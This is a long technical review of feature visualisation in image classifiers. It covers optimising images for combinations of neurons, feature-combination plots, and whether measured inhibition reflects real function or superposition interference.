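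TensorFlow's *DeepDream* tutorial does not square the activations. It adds the average activation of mixed3 to that of mixed5, which corrects for the layers' sizes but not for the scale of their activations. *Feature Visualization II* also produces dreamlike pictures without squaring, by starting from a photograph of flowers and maximising the sum of all activations in one InceptionV3 layer. A plain sum can do this because inactive neurons have a gradient of zero after a ReLU, so the optimisation acts only on features that the photograph already activates.

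An optimised image can also contain a combination of features that was not part of the objective. When Mordvintsev and colleagues optimised images for the single category "dumbbell", every dumbbell had a muscular arm attached. They suggest that the training photographs may never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Likewise, two features may appear together in a joint image because they often appeared together in the training photographs.

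### Adding two neurons

In DeepDream, the photograph determines which features are amplified. To study a particular pair, researchers had to specify it in the objective. *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow* (izgzhen, 2018) is a repost of a tutorial Mordvintsev wrote in 2016. One objective in the tutorial adds channels 65 and 139 of a convolution inside stage 4d of InceptionV1. The tutorial's only comment is that a linear combination of features "often gives a 'mixture' pattern".

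In the example that later work cites most readily, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised an image for the sum of two neurons, one that responds to black-and-white images and one that responds to mosaics, and got a black-and-white mosaic. They compared this to arithmetic on word vectors, the lists of numbers that a program such as Word2Vec assigns to words. Adding and subtracting these vectors can lead from one word to a related one.

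Neuron arithmetic is less like word-vector arithmetic than it looks. Word-vector arithmetic adds two points that the model has already computed and then looks for a word near the result, whereas neuron arithmetic adds two terms to an objective and uses gradient ascent to find an image. The black-and-white mosaic is also an easy case because its two features hardly compete. A preference for black and white limits an image's colours but hardly constrains its shapes, which are mainly what make it a mosaic. We would therefore expect a black-and-white mosaic even if no later neuron ever used the two features together.

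Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledged that they had little guidance in choosing what to add. They had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", and did not know whether particularly meaningful directions exist. They also noted that a picture can show how a few directions interact, but hundreds interact in the network.

### Interpolating between two neurons

A joint image shows only one mixture of two features. To show the transition between them, *Feature Visualization* makes a series of frames in which the weight moves gradually from one channel to the other. With five frames, the first channel's weights might be 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and the second channel's the reverse.

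If the program optimises each frame independently, the frames don't line up. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) explains that the ascent lays out the image differently every time, even for the same objective, so eyes and other landmarks jump from place to place. These jumps make it hard to see the much smaller differences that come from changing the weights.

The remedy is to let the frames share part of their encoding:

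$$P^i = \sigma\left(P^i_{\text{unique}} + P_{\text{shared}}\right)$$

Here $P^i$ is frame $i$. Each frame has its own unique part, and all frames use the same shared part, which usually has a lower resolution. The function $\sigma$ squeezes the combined parts into the range of valid pixel values. Lucid, the code library that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published with their article, uses shared parts with between half and one sixteenth of the frames' resolution. A landmark that forms in the shared part appears at the same place in every frame.

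Sharing changes which of several solutions the ascent finds, but not what each frame maximises. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* illustrates this with two numbers, $x$ and $y$, that each minimise $(z^2 - 1)^2$, a function with two equally good minima at 1 and −1. Suppose $x$ starts at 0.5 and $y$ at −0.1. Optimised separately, $x$ goes to 1 and $y$ to −1. Now let $x = u + s$ and $y = v + s$, with $s$ shared. At the start, $x$ pushes $s$ up at a rate of 1.5 and $y$ pushes it down at 0.4, so $s$ rises at 1.1. Since $v$ falls at 0.4, $y$ rises at 0.7. It then crosses zero and ends at 1, the same minimum as $x$.

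The second remedy does change the objective. *Feature Visualization* adds a small alignment term that rewards neighbouring frames for having similar activations in lower layers. With this term, a frame no longer maximises its own mixture of the two channels, because the optimisation trades some of that score for similarity to neighbouring frames.

Both remedies affect what a reader may conclude from a smooth series. In one series made with Lucid, a yellow swirl gradually turns into an eye. The swirl and the eye occupy the same spot because the frames share an encoding, so the two need not be related in the network. If the frames share their whole encoding, they all come out identical, however much their weights differ. Alignment could even hide the abrupt switch that occurs at equal weights when the trade-off bends inward, because frames tied to each other might change gradually there.

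### Scores from a pair in different layers

Lucid prints the value of the objective, so its example code provides scores, which are rarer than pictures. One example combines channel 111 of stage 4b, which the code labels "large fluffy", with channel 476 of stage 4a, labelled "art". Another optimises two channels in the same run but gives each its own image. The table shows the scores after 512 steps.

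| Channels | Images in the joint run | Scores alone | Sum of separate scores | Joint score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 of 4b and 476 of 4a | One, for both channels | 791.3 and 1,146.8 | 1,938.1 | 1,272.9 | 0.66 |
| 476 and 460 of 4a | Two, one per channel | 1,281.2 and 1,672.5 | 2,953.7 | 2,810.6 | 0.95 |

The fluffy and art channels together have an attained share of 0.66. Two unrelated linear features with the same separate maxima would reach only 0.72 under a fixed limit on contrast, so most of the one-third shortfall need not come from conflict between the channels. The remaining gap is small, and the linear case is only a rough baseline for real channels.

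The total also doesn't show how much each channel contributed. If the art channel reached its full 1,146.8 in the joint image, the fluffy channel reached 126.1, or 16 per cent of its own maximum. If the fluffy channel reached its full 791.3, the art channel reached 481.6, or 42 per cent. Any split between these two fits the printed score. The joint score is only 11 per cent higher than the art channel's score alone, so the image might mostly activate the art channel and only slightly activate the fluffy one. Printing each channel's score separately would have settled this.

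The run with two images gives a rough estimate of the noise. Its channels couldn't interact, since neither could affect the other's image, but their total still fell 5 per cent short of the separate scores. Random starting images and random transformations probably explain most of the shortfall. Channel 476 of stage 4a appears in both rows and scored 1,146.8 in one run and 1,281.2 in the other. The two examples use different versions of the library, which may have contributed to the difference. With the higher figure, the share for the fluffy and art pair drops to 0.61. The uncertainty from a single run is therefore about as large as the gap between the pair's score and the linear baseline.

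### Where each feature appears

Some joint images assign each feature to a region in advance. *Neural synthesis, feature visualization, and DeepDream notes*, a tutorial for artists and programmers, credits Mike Tyka with introducing masks to do this. Its code computes a separate gradient for each channel, normalises it, multiplies it by a mask that sets how strongly it affects each pixel, and adds the results to the image. One example blends a channel of stage 4c into a channel of stage 4d across a picture 1,024 pixels wide. From left to right, one mask rises from 0 to 1 while the other falls from 1 to 0.

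Because of the normalisation, this is one of the few demonstrations that deals with differences in scale between layers. However, the programmer chose the layout, and the smooth blend in the middle of the picture results from the smooth masks. As with PCGrad, there is no joint score for judging the result.

The InceptionV3 picture with the patchy eyes in *Feature Visualization I* was made from channel 199 of Mixed 6a and channel 201 of Mixed 6b without masks, so gradient ascent alone divided the space between them. Two simple checks would help to tell whether competition for pixels, inhibition or chance caused this division. If the eyes moved when the starting noise changed, their location would be due to chance. A map of each channel's activation over the finished image would show whether the Mixed 6a channel was strongly active exactly where the eyes were missing, or whether those regions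 activated neither channel.

A second observation in *Feature Visualization I* is harder to explain. A channel in Mixed 6b has 289 neurons, one at each position in a 17 by 17 grid. The code starts with the neuron in the top left corner and adds the others to the objective one at a time, row by row from left to right, making a new image at each step. It uses the same random seed throughout, so every image starts from the same noise.

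Optimising one neuron alone visibly changes only a small patch at that neuron's position, but in the joint images each added neuron changes the whole picture. For example, rope-like shapes near the top left corner keep shifting even while the code adds neurons that, alone, affect only the bottom right. *Feature Visualization I* argues that this would not happen if the neurons were linearly independent, and says the cause is "not clear".

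Linear independence is probably the wrong thing to look for, because two neurons can compute quite different functions of the image and still depend on some of the same pixels. Two other explanations are more likely, though both are inferences that the published images do not test.

One reason jointly optimised neurons affect each other's patterns is that their receptive fields overlap. A neuron's receptive field extends beyond the patch that visibly changes when the neuron is optimised alone, which is only the field's centre. Neurons too far apart to share pixels can still be connected through the neurons between them. If adding a neuron to the objective alters some pixels, its neighbour's best pattern changes, then the next neuron's, and so on across the image.

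The second is that the ascent depends on its path. The same starting noise guarantees the same result only if every step is the same. A new neuron changes the first step slightly, and later steps can magnify the difference until the ascent settles on another arrangement of equally good ropes. *Feature Visualization I* hints at this sensitivity. With the seed fixed, the code produced identical images on a local computer but different ones on Google Colab, an online service for running code. The article tentatively attributes this to rounding errors. If errors this small can visibly change the picture, so can an extra neuron.

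A simple control would be to keep the same neurons and change one pixel of the starting noise slightly. If the ropes shifted as much as they do when a neuron is added, their movement would not be evidence of interactions between neurons.

### Many channels at once

Adding more channels makes it harder to see what each contributes. To address this, *The Mind's Eye* (Stergiou, 2021) uses photographs to choose both the channels and their weights. The method passes a set of photographs through a classifier, groups them by their activations in one layer, and takes the ten closest to the centre of each group. A weighted average of these ten photographs is the starting image, and an average of their activations, using the same weights, is the target. The method then keeps the $k$ channels with the highest target activations.

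Stergiou's objective begins with the dot product of the image's activations $a_j$ and the targets $t_j$:

$$DM = \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,t_j$$

This objective is a weighted sum whose weights are the target activations. Stergiou found that maximising it also increases "feature entanglement", mixing features that don't form one concept in the image, because so many changes to the image can raise the total. With a target of $(3, 1)$, for example, an image that matches the target exactly scores 10, while an image with activations of $(4, 0)$ scores 12 even though it lacks the second feature.

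Stergiou therefore added a term that penalises the distance between the activations and the target. The distance is 0 for the matching image and 1.4 for the image that scores 12, so this term favours the match. Which image scores higher overall depends on the weight of the distance term, whose shape and scale the program adjusts as it runs. Another penalty limits activations in the preceding layer.

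The published pictures come from three classifiers in the ResNet family of very deep convolutional networks. They show bananas using 50 channels, a padlock using 30 and screws using 100. Stergiou concludes that 30 channels are enough to describe the general appearance of a padlock. For the screws, later layers produced a metallic surface, a thread and a round or hexagonal head, while earlier layers produced only a general outline.

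The padlock conclusion is weakened by the starting image, which is an average of real padlock photographs, so some of the padlock was there before the ascent began. Stergiou reports no run that starts from noise, and none that uses 30 randomly chosen channels with the same starting image. Either would show how much of the object comes from the selected channels. The comparison between layers is somewhat stronger, because the details differ even though each layer's picture has the same kind of starting image.

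### Whole activation vectors

With a strong distance term, optimisation produces an image that reproduces a given set of activations rather than one that maximises them. Activation grids take a similar approach with all of a layer's channels. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* passes a photograph through InceptionV1 and records the activation vector, the list of all channels' activations, at each position in a layer. It then optimises a small image for each vector and arranges the images in a grid, with 196 images for a layer of 14 by 14 positions. It can also enlarge cells with longer vectors to show where the network detected features most strongly.

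The photograph determines which channels to combine and in what proportions, so the researcher no longer has to guess a direction. But each cell merges everything detected at its position, and the article acknowledges that the merged concepts are hard to separate. It therefore also uses matrix factorisation to split the layer's activations into a few groups of neurons that tend to be active together. Each photograph needs its own groups. The article calls these displays "speculative".

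*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* covers a million photographs, while a grid covers only one. The method takes the activation vector at one random position in each photograph and arranges the vectors on a flat map so that similar ones are close together. It then divides the map into cells, averages the vectors in each cell, and optimises one image per average with the dot-times-cosine objective. The article compares neurons to letters and their common combinations to words, because a list of words gives far more information about English than the alphabet does.

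The atlas of stage 4c moves from animal heads to fur, then to legs and feet on various kinds of ground, and then to beaches and open water. Other parts of the map show text, people, and fruit, which is arranged mostly by colour. The article also shows which parts of the map support a given category. For "fireboat", the stage 4d atlas highlights clusters of windows, cranes and water. The windows cluster supports "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", and the watery background helps to separate the two.

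The atlas improves on hand-picked pairs because its combinations come from photographs, so each one at least approximates something the network computes in ordinary use. However, it cannot show combinations that are missing from the sampled photographs. Each image is also made from an average of many vectors, so it may depict a blend that no photograph produced. The smooth paths across the map, such as the one from few fruits to many, exist in the flattened layout and, according to the article, may behave differently in the original activation space.

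According to the article, the atlas shows why adding a picture of a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale can switch the network's answer to "great white shark". Unlike the black-and-white mosaic, the atlas led to a prediction that anyone can test by adding the baseball and reading the network's output.

### Selection, repetition and controls

The pairs in these demonstrations are a tiny and unrepresentative sample. *Neural synthesis, feature visualization, and DeepDream notes* counts 7,548 channels in InceptionV1, including those inside each stage, which makes about 28 million possible pairs. Lucid's example code for adding neurons lists two sets of six channels, labelled "frames", "bird beaks", "brush strokes" and so on, which were evidently chosen because people can recognise what they respond to. *Feature Visualization* says that its pictures of random directions were "hand-picked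 for interpretability". Recognisable channels may well combine more cleanly than ordinary ones, so the success of the mosaic cannot be used to estimate how often neuron arithmetic works.

Repeated runs from different starting points are just as rare. A single picture can't show which details would recur in another run, and the ropes and the missing eyes might not. Controls, such as the randomly chosen pairs needed as a baseline for the attained share, are rarer still.

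Computing time can't explain these gaps. Mordvintsev's 2016 tutorial produced an image in a few seconds on a graphics processor. A hundred random pairs with ten starts each would require 3,000 images, since each start needs two separate images and a joint one. At five seconds per image, this would take a little over four hours.

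## Experiments on which features one image can hold

A single joint score doesn't show how much each feature contributed to it, so Hamblin and colleagues measured the two activations separately in their study of feature combinations. They also chose pairs according to how the neurons respond to photographs, since a hand-picked pair reveals little about pairs in general.

Their paper opens with an AI-generated picture of a "broccoli elephant". People recognise both broccoli and elephant in it, although no photograph shows such an animal. An image generator will produce odd combinations on request, but a classifier such as InceptionV1 only takes in images and returns scores. If two of its features never activate together on photographs, the network may be unable to activate both at once, or the photographs may lack the combination. Joint activation maximisation can help to distinguish between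 these explanations because it isn't restricted to existing photographs.

### How to read a feature-combination plot

Hamblin and colleagues passed a sample of ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and calculated the correlations between neurons in each layer. They picked pairs whose correlation was the highest, the lowest, or the closest to zero in their layer. They then rescaled each neuron's activations so that its separate maximum equals 1.

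Next they set 60 target directions, 6 degrees apart, around the full circle. An angle of 0 degrees means neuron 1 alone, 45 degrees means both neurons equally active, and 225 degrees means both equally far below zero. Negative targets are possible because the activations are taken before the ReLU. For each direction they optimised five images from different random noise, using the dot-times-cosine objective with an exponent of 4. They summarise the resulting 300 images per pair in one plot.

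| Element of the plot | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Axes | The two rescaled activations, with each neuron's separate maximum at the tip |
| Grey cloud | The activations that photographs cause |
| Points | For each target direction, the activations of the best of the five images |
| Small pictures around the edge | The optimised images for every other direction |
| Red loop | The average score of the five images, drawn at the target angle |

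A point can lie in a different direction from the one the optimisation aimed for. If the network can't produce a combination, the points for that part of the circle drift towards directions it can produce, which leaves a gap in the ring. Each part of the red loop stays at its target angle and moves inwards instead. The loop's scale is arbitrary, so a reader can compare its distance from the centre at two angles, but not with the points' distances.

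With this exponent, the score falls quickly as an image moves away from its target. An image 15 degrees off keeps 84 per cent of its on-target score, and one 30 degrees off keeps 49 per cent. An image that activates only one neuron is 45 degrees off the balanced target and keeps 18 per cent. If the loop's distance from the origin at 45 degrees is less than 18 per cent of its distance along the axes, images that excite one neuron probably push the other below zero.

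The points also show the best image from the random starts, while the loop shows the average. A good point next to a dent in the loop means some starts found the combination and others did not.

### Four kinds of pair

The clearest conflict is in conv2d2, the last ordinary convolution before the Inception stages, where neurons have receptive fields 19 pixels wide. The two most anti-correlated neurons in this layer respond to gratings (patterns of parallel stripes) in opposite orientations. Photographs rarely activate both neurons above zero, and optimised images barely do so, which is why the red loop collapses in the upper right quadrant of the plot. Other pairs are also anti-correlated on photographs, but their loops do not collapse this way.

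Two further pairs of neurons have no correlation on photographs, but their plots are quite different. In the first pair, each neuron loses activation in proportion to what the other gains, while the second pair can reach almost any combination of activations with little loss.

| Pair | Correlation on photographs | Result of joint optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed gratings in conv2d2 | Lowest in the layer | Both above zero is almost out of reach |
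| Other anti-correlated pairs | Negative | Both above zero is possible |
| Uncorrelated, competing | About zero | Linear trade-off |
| Uncorrelated, compatible | About zero | Almost no trade-off |

The trade-off curve described earlier is linear when $p = 1$, and each neuron then reaches 0.5 at the balanced point. Hamblin and colleagues say only that the compatible pair has a "much higher" $p$. At $p = 10$, for example, each neuron would reach 0.93.

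Both results differ from the 0.71 that unrelated linear features reach when they share a fixed amount of contrast. That baseline probably applies here, because Hamblin and colleagues refer to magnitude-constrained optimisation for their regularisation. This method keeps the amount of each spatial frequency constant and, as *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) explains, adjusts only the phase, meaning where the light and dark parts of each wave fall. Two linear filters with independent random weights would also reach about 0.71 each under this constraint. The competing pair therefore conflicts more than unrelated filters would, and the compatible pair conflicts less, although neither relation shows up in the correlations.

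How often two features occur together doesn't show whether they exclude each other. The correlation of two neurons depends on which photographs someone collected, and a different collection could change it even if the network stayed the same. The outer edge of the plot, which marks the joint activations an image can reach, depends on the network's weights and the regulariser.

### What could make the gratings exclude each other

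The loop collapses only in the quadrant where both activations would pass through the ReLU. Hamblin and colleagues suggest that the network learned a constraint against this combination because it would cause errors in later layers.

A small model shows how such a constraint could work. Suppose an earlier layer detects the two stripe orientations with activations $p$ and $q$, each between 0 and 1, and the two grating neurons compute

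$$y_1 = p - kq \qquad\qquad y_2 = q - kp$$

where $k$ is the strength of the inhibition. With $k = 0.5$, an image containing both orientations at full strength gives each neuron 0.5. With $k = 2$, the same image gives each neuron −1, and no values of $p$ and $q$ make both positive, because $p$ would have to exceed $2q$ while $q$ exceeded $2p$. Both neurons can still be negative together, and each can be positive alone. Inhibition stronger than excitation therefore removes one quadrant out of four, as in the plot. The result depends on the ReLU in the earlier layer. If $p$ and $q$ could both be −1, both neurons would reach 1.

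The hypothetical "pointy" and "rounded" features compute $x$ and $-x$, so they can never have the same sign. Their plot would therefore be empty in the lower left quadrant as well as the upper right.

A network can also learn nearly opposite features because it has fewer dimensions than features. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, on 12 features with correlations arranged in a circle. When the compressed code had between 6 and 10 dimensions, the autoencoder with a ReLU placed features in antipodal pairs, pointing in opposite directions. Activating one feature pushes its partner below zero, and the ReLU sets the negative value to zero. Antipodal features behave like $x$ and $-x$, apart from a small constant, so this arrangement fits the gratings less well than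 strong mutual inhibition does.

How often features occur together in the training data can affect whether they can be active together, although the two are not the same. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note with preliminary results, describes a small network trained on two sets of 100 features, with only one set active on any input. The learned weights between the two sets varied more than the weights within a set, and some were very large and negative. Strong inhibition between features from different sets doesn't increase the training loss, because no training example contains both.

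This offers a second explanation for the gratings. Perhaps the combination would do no harm in later layers, and nothing in training kept it possible. Both explanations predict the same plot, but a researcher could compare them by setting both neurons to high values while the network classifies photographs and measuring how much its accuracy falls. If accuracy fell no more than it does for other pairs from the same layer, there would be much less support for the idea of a protective constraint.

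### How much a failed optimisation proves

An image that strongly activates two neurons proves that both can be strongly active at once, however strange the image looks. A failed search is much weaker evidence that they can't be, because such an image may exist where gradient ascent didn't find it, or only among images that the regulariser rules out.

The gratings are unlikely to be the result of bad luck with the random noise. About six of the target directions lie between 30 and 60 degrees, and each has five starts, so there were about 30 attempts at a fairly balanced combination. If each start had a one in ten chance of finding one, all 30 would fail only about 4 per cent of the time. But every attempt used the same regulariser and method of ascent, so if either prevents the combination, all the attempts would fail.

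Several additions would strengthen the case:

- The ascent could start from the rare photographs that activate both neurons slightly, or from an image with the two gratings laid over each other.
- It could maximise the smaller of the two activations, and it could run with several different regularisers.
- Deleting the inhibitory connections and repeating the optimisation would test the proposed mechanism directly. If the combination then became easy, inhibition would be the likely cause.
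- A mathematical upper bound on the joint activation could settle the matter. This would be hard for deep neurons, but a conv2d2 neuron sees only 19 by 19 pixels in three colours, or 1,083 numbers, through three convolutions.

The sample is also very small. Conv2d2 has 192 channels, which form 18,336 pairs, and the collapse appears in a pair that Hamblin and colleagues chose for its extreme correlation. Their short paper, presented as a conference poster in August 2024, doesn't report how many pairs combine easily. Testing a hundred randomly chosen pairs would require 30,000 images for the directions, which would take about 42 hours at five seconds per image.

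There seems to be no direct replication from 2025 or 2026, but researchers still use summed objectives. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* selects the neurons that contribute most to a classifier's decision, optimises one image for the plain sum of their activations, and treats the result as a picture of what they encode. Optimising a plain sum can fail to activate some of those neurons without any indication, so a feature-combination plot or a list of each neuron's activation would be a useful check. Most of the related later work examines how excitation and inhibition combine inside a network, which Hamblin and colleagues had also studied.

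### Images that excite and inhibit one feature

A feature-combination plot can show that two neurons conflict, but not which earlier features are responsible. Even for a single feature, minimising its activation is a misleading way to find out what suppresses it. The ReLU turns both −1 and −100 into zero, so training does little to shape what happens far below zero.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, argue that inhibition has a different role from excitation. They point out that about half of the learned weights in a typical deep network are negative, and propose that these weights surround each feature with a set of patterns it should not respond to. For example, a neuron for curves may receive an excitation of 3 from a curve and 2 from a straight line that covers some of the same pixels. An inhibition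 of 2 from a line detector cancels the unwanted response to the line. On a blank image, the same inhibition would have no effect because the neuron's output is already zero. They tested their account with "virtual lesioning", which disables inhibitory connections.

If inhibition matters mainly where there is something to cancel, the most informative images are those that strongly excite and strongly inhibit a feature at once. Hamblin and colleagues call them maximally tense images in their study of inhibition, which Hamblin and colleagues presented at a machine learning workshop in 2024. To find the two forces, they calculate how much each activation $a_i$ of an earlier layer contributes to a feature $f$, again as activation times gradient, and add up the positive and negative attributions separately:

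$$A_i = a_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i} \qquad\qquad E = \sum_{A_i > 0} A_i \qquad\qquad I = \sum_{A_i < 0} |A_i|$$

Here $E$ is the total excitation and $I$ is the total inhibition. Splitting the attributions is only useful if $E - I$ is close to the activation. The earlier comparison of summed attributions with class scores supports that assumption for most layers. The invented values in the following table show what information the split adds.

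| Image | Excitation $E$ | Inhibition $I$ | Activation before the ReLU | Activation after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak evidence, no conflict | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tense | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Tense and suppressed | 10 | 12 | −2 | 0 |

The weak image and the tense one have the same activation, and a search for strongly activating images would miss both. After the ReLU, the suppressed image is indistinguishable from the blank one. The gradient for the suppressed image is also zero after the ReLU, so the attributions have to use the activation before it.

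Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, consider the product of activation and gradient prone to noise because it relies on the gradient at a single point. Their standard method is integrated gradients, which accumulates the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a blank image, to the actual image. Its attributions are guaranteed to add up to the difference between the outputs for these two inputs. The method needs several gradient calculations per image, and they used ten.

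### Where the conflict happens

Hamblin and colleagues illustrate tension with the curve detector mixed3b:379 (channel 379 of InceptionV1's stage 3b). Each neuron in the earlier layers has a position, so the positive and negative attributions form two maps of the image. In some tense images the maps peak at different places, because one part excites the curve detector and another inhibits it. In other tense images the maps peak at the same place.

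If the exciting and inhibiting features are in different parts of the image, covering the inhibiting region should raise the activation, which is easy to test. If they are in the same place, no crop can separate them, and the researcher needs a way to separate features that share pixels.

Conflict between positions in an image appears to be common in early layers. Melander and colleagues passed all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs through ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, and measured how much each position in a channel raised or lowered the score of the top category. Early channels that raised the score strongly at some positions also tended to lower it strongly at others. This correlation weakened with depth. They suggest that edges and textures repeat across an image, so early channels have to push both ways to cancel the repetition. Because they measured a channel's effect on the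 final score, whereas Hamblin and colleagues measured the influences on one feature, their result supports the general pattern rather than the specific case of the curve detector.

To show conflict at a single place, Hamblin and colleagues produce two pictures, called attribution inversions, from one photograph. One shows the content that excites the feature, and the other shows the content that inhibits it. Both are joint images in the sense used here, since each represents many earlier neurons at once. The neurons are weighted by what they contribute on that photograph, so the researcher doesn't have to guess which ones to combine.

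*Feature Accentuation* (Hamblin, Fel and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the group, describes a suitable way to make such pictures. The researchers start the ascent from a photograph rather than from noise, and choose the image encoding, random transformations and regulariser so that the result resembles both the photograph and the target feature. The picture therefore stays recognisable and keeps its layout. They also checked that the network processes these images along much the same internal route as natural ones. However, some of what the viewer sees comes from the starting photograph, as with the padlock that began as an average of photographs.

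Pictures made separately from positive and negative contributions can still look alike. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) uses a different inversion method to reconstruct images from the channels of a late layer. Reconstructions from channels with positive weights for a class and from those with negative weights both contained the object and its background. Only their signed sum concentrated on the object. A component shared by all channels made up on average 77.4 per cent of the reconstructions' energy in one network tested on photographs of birds, and 95.9 per cent in another tested on photographs of pets. A background in the inhibitory picture is therefore not evidence that the background inhibits anything if it also appears in the excitatory picture.

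An attribution inversion explains only one photograph, so Hamblin and colleagues built an attribution atlas, which maps the different ways that many images excite and inhibit a chosen feature. An activation atlas groups images by everything the layer detects in them. Grouping them by attribution ignores differences that don't affect the chosen feature and separates images that reach the same activation for different reasons. The weak and tense images in the table above would be far apart in an attribution atlas, despite their equal activations.

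### Overlap that looks like conflict

Hamblin and colleagues then raise a serious objection to their own method. Strong positive and negative attributions also appear when an image contains something unrelated to the feature, if the two share neurons.

For example, a layer might have four neurons. Feature 1 activates all four equally, so at a strength of 10 it sets each of them to 5. A later neuron reads feature 2 from the same layer with weights of 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. If an image contains only feature 1, the four attributions for feature 2 are 2.5, 2.5, −2.5 and −2.5. Excitation and inhibition are both 5, so the image looks very tense for feature 2 although it contains nothing relevant to it. The directions of the two features are perpendicular, and the cancellation only means that feature 1 has no net effect on the later neuron.

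To examine the problem where the right answer is known, Hamblin and colleagues trained toy networks of the kind that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, introduced. One task was to return the absolute values of six inputs. A network can compute an absolute value exactly with two hidden neurons, because

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

Twelve hidden neurons are therefore enough to give each input its own pair. Each input then contributes nothing to the other five outputs, and no output needs inhibition. Hamblin and colleagues reduced the number of hidden neurons step by step from 12 to 6, so that inputs had to share them. An input can then activate neurons that also contribute to another output, and negative contributions have to cancel the unwanted effect on that output. This produces the same combination of strong excitation and strong inhibition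 found in a maximally tense image, even though the absolute value of one input does not depend on the other inputs.

They found the same pattern with networks that compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR makes the ambiguity especially clear because it also needs real inhibition. One way to compute it is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

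With $a = b = 1$, the two terms are 2 and −2. This cancellation is the purpose of the calculation, because without the second term the network would give a positive output when both inputs are 1. If several XOR calculations share hidden neurons, an input to one of them can cause opposing contributions in another that look similar in the attributions but mean nothing.

Hamblin and colleagues found that in deep layers of real vision networks, the same images score high on tension for many features. If tension reflected the specific inputs that should inhibit each feature, the high-scoring images should differ between features. Superposition predicts the overlap, because an image that strongly activates one feature will cause opposing contributions to every feature that shares its neurons. High overall activity could also produce some of the overlap, since doubling every activation in a layer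 roughly doubles both excitation and inhibition. Comparing images with equal total activation would separate the two causes.

Overlap can also distort the excitatory side. Prieto and colleagues trained an autoencoder to record which of 10,000 words occur in passages from Wikipedia. It gave similar directions to words that often appear together, so "December" helped it reconstruct "Christmas". An attribution would correctly show that contribution, but it wouldn't follow that the network has a mechanism that uses the month to detect Christmas.

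### Testing whether inhibition has a function

How much conflict an image appears to contain depends partly on whether the researcher counts individual neurons or whole features. In the four-neuron example, feature 1 treated as a single unit contributes a total of zero to feature 2, so the apparent conflict disappears. A sparse autoencoder that recovered the two features correctly would have this effect.

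Larger units can also hide real conflict. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) calculate the contribution of every path through a network, where a path passes through one neuron per layer. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and chose a neuron in its first hidden layer that was often active but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3" on images of that digit. This neuron affects the scores through 16,384 (128 × 128) paths. On these images its excitatory and inhibitory paths nearly cancelled, although each group was about as strong as when the neuron had a large effect. A method that gives each neuron one number would have missed the conflict. The result doesn't show that the cancellation serves a purpose, because paths through shared neurons can cancel for the same reason as in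 the toy networks.

Finding the right features wouldn't remove the ambiguity either. When the directions of two features overlap, the network has a connection between them even if that connection serves no purpose. Olah and colleagues call such connections interference weights. In their more realistic toy network, some interference weights are as large as some useful weights, so discarding the small weights doesn't separate the two kinds.

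Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found that in a trained transformer with 2.9 million parameters, the strongest direct connection from the text fragment "IN" to a possible next fragment led to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. They judged each connection by removing it and measuring the change in training loss, counting it as helpful if the loss rose and harmful if it fell. Both kinds occurred across the whole range of connection sizes.

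Methods that need less compute are less dependable. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested several attribution methods on the toy model of Olah and colleagues, and most did poorly at separating the interference weights from the useful ones. A method that learns its attributions through training did best.

Researchers could apply the removal test to the curve detector by deleting one inhibitory connection at a time and measuring classification errors on many photographs. A rise in errors would be good evidence that the inhibition has a function. If errors did not rise, the result would be harder to interpret for pairs like the opposed gratings, because photographs so rarely activate both neurons. Deleting the inhibition between them might barely change the error rate but still make possible a joint image that was previously unreachable.

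## Whether combinations of neurons are easier to interpret than single neurons

An image optimised for the sum of two channels in the same layer is useful only if the direction they define is interpretable. If most directions are as interpretable as single channels, almost any pair is worth visualising. But if single channels are more interpretable than most directions, most mixtures of them will give images that are hard to read, however good the optimisation. Researchers have disagreed about which is true since 2013, partly because they measured interpretability in different ways.

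### Random directions and single neurons

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared neurons with random directions by looking at images from outside the training set. For a direction $v$ they collected the images that extend furthest along it:

$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{I}} \langle \phi(x), v \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of images, $\phi(x)$ is the vector of a layer's activations, and the brackets denote a dot product. In a network trained on handwritten digits, one neuron picked out digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. On AlexNet, a photograph classifier older than InceptionV1, single neurons and random directions again both picked out images with something in common. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that neurons are no better than random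 directions for inspecting what a layer represents.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, reached the opposite conclusion with a stricter measure. They assembled a collection of images with labels for individual pixels, covering colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each channel they marked the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5 per cent, and compared the marked pixels $M$ with the pixels $L$ that carry a given label:

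$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

A channel counts as a detector for a concept if this overlap exceeds 0.04. This is a low threshold, since if $M$ and $L$ cover equal areas, only about 8 per cent of the marked pixels have to fall on the concept.

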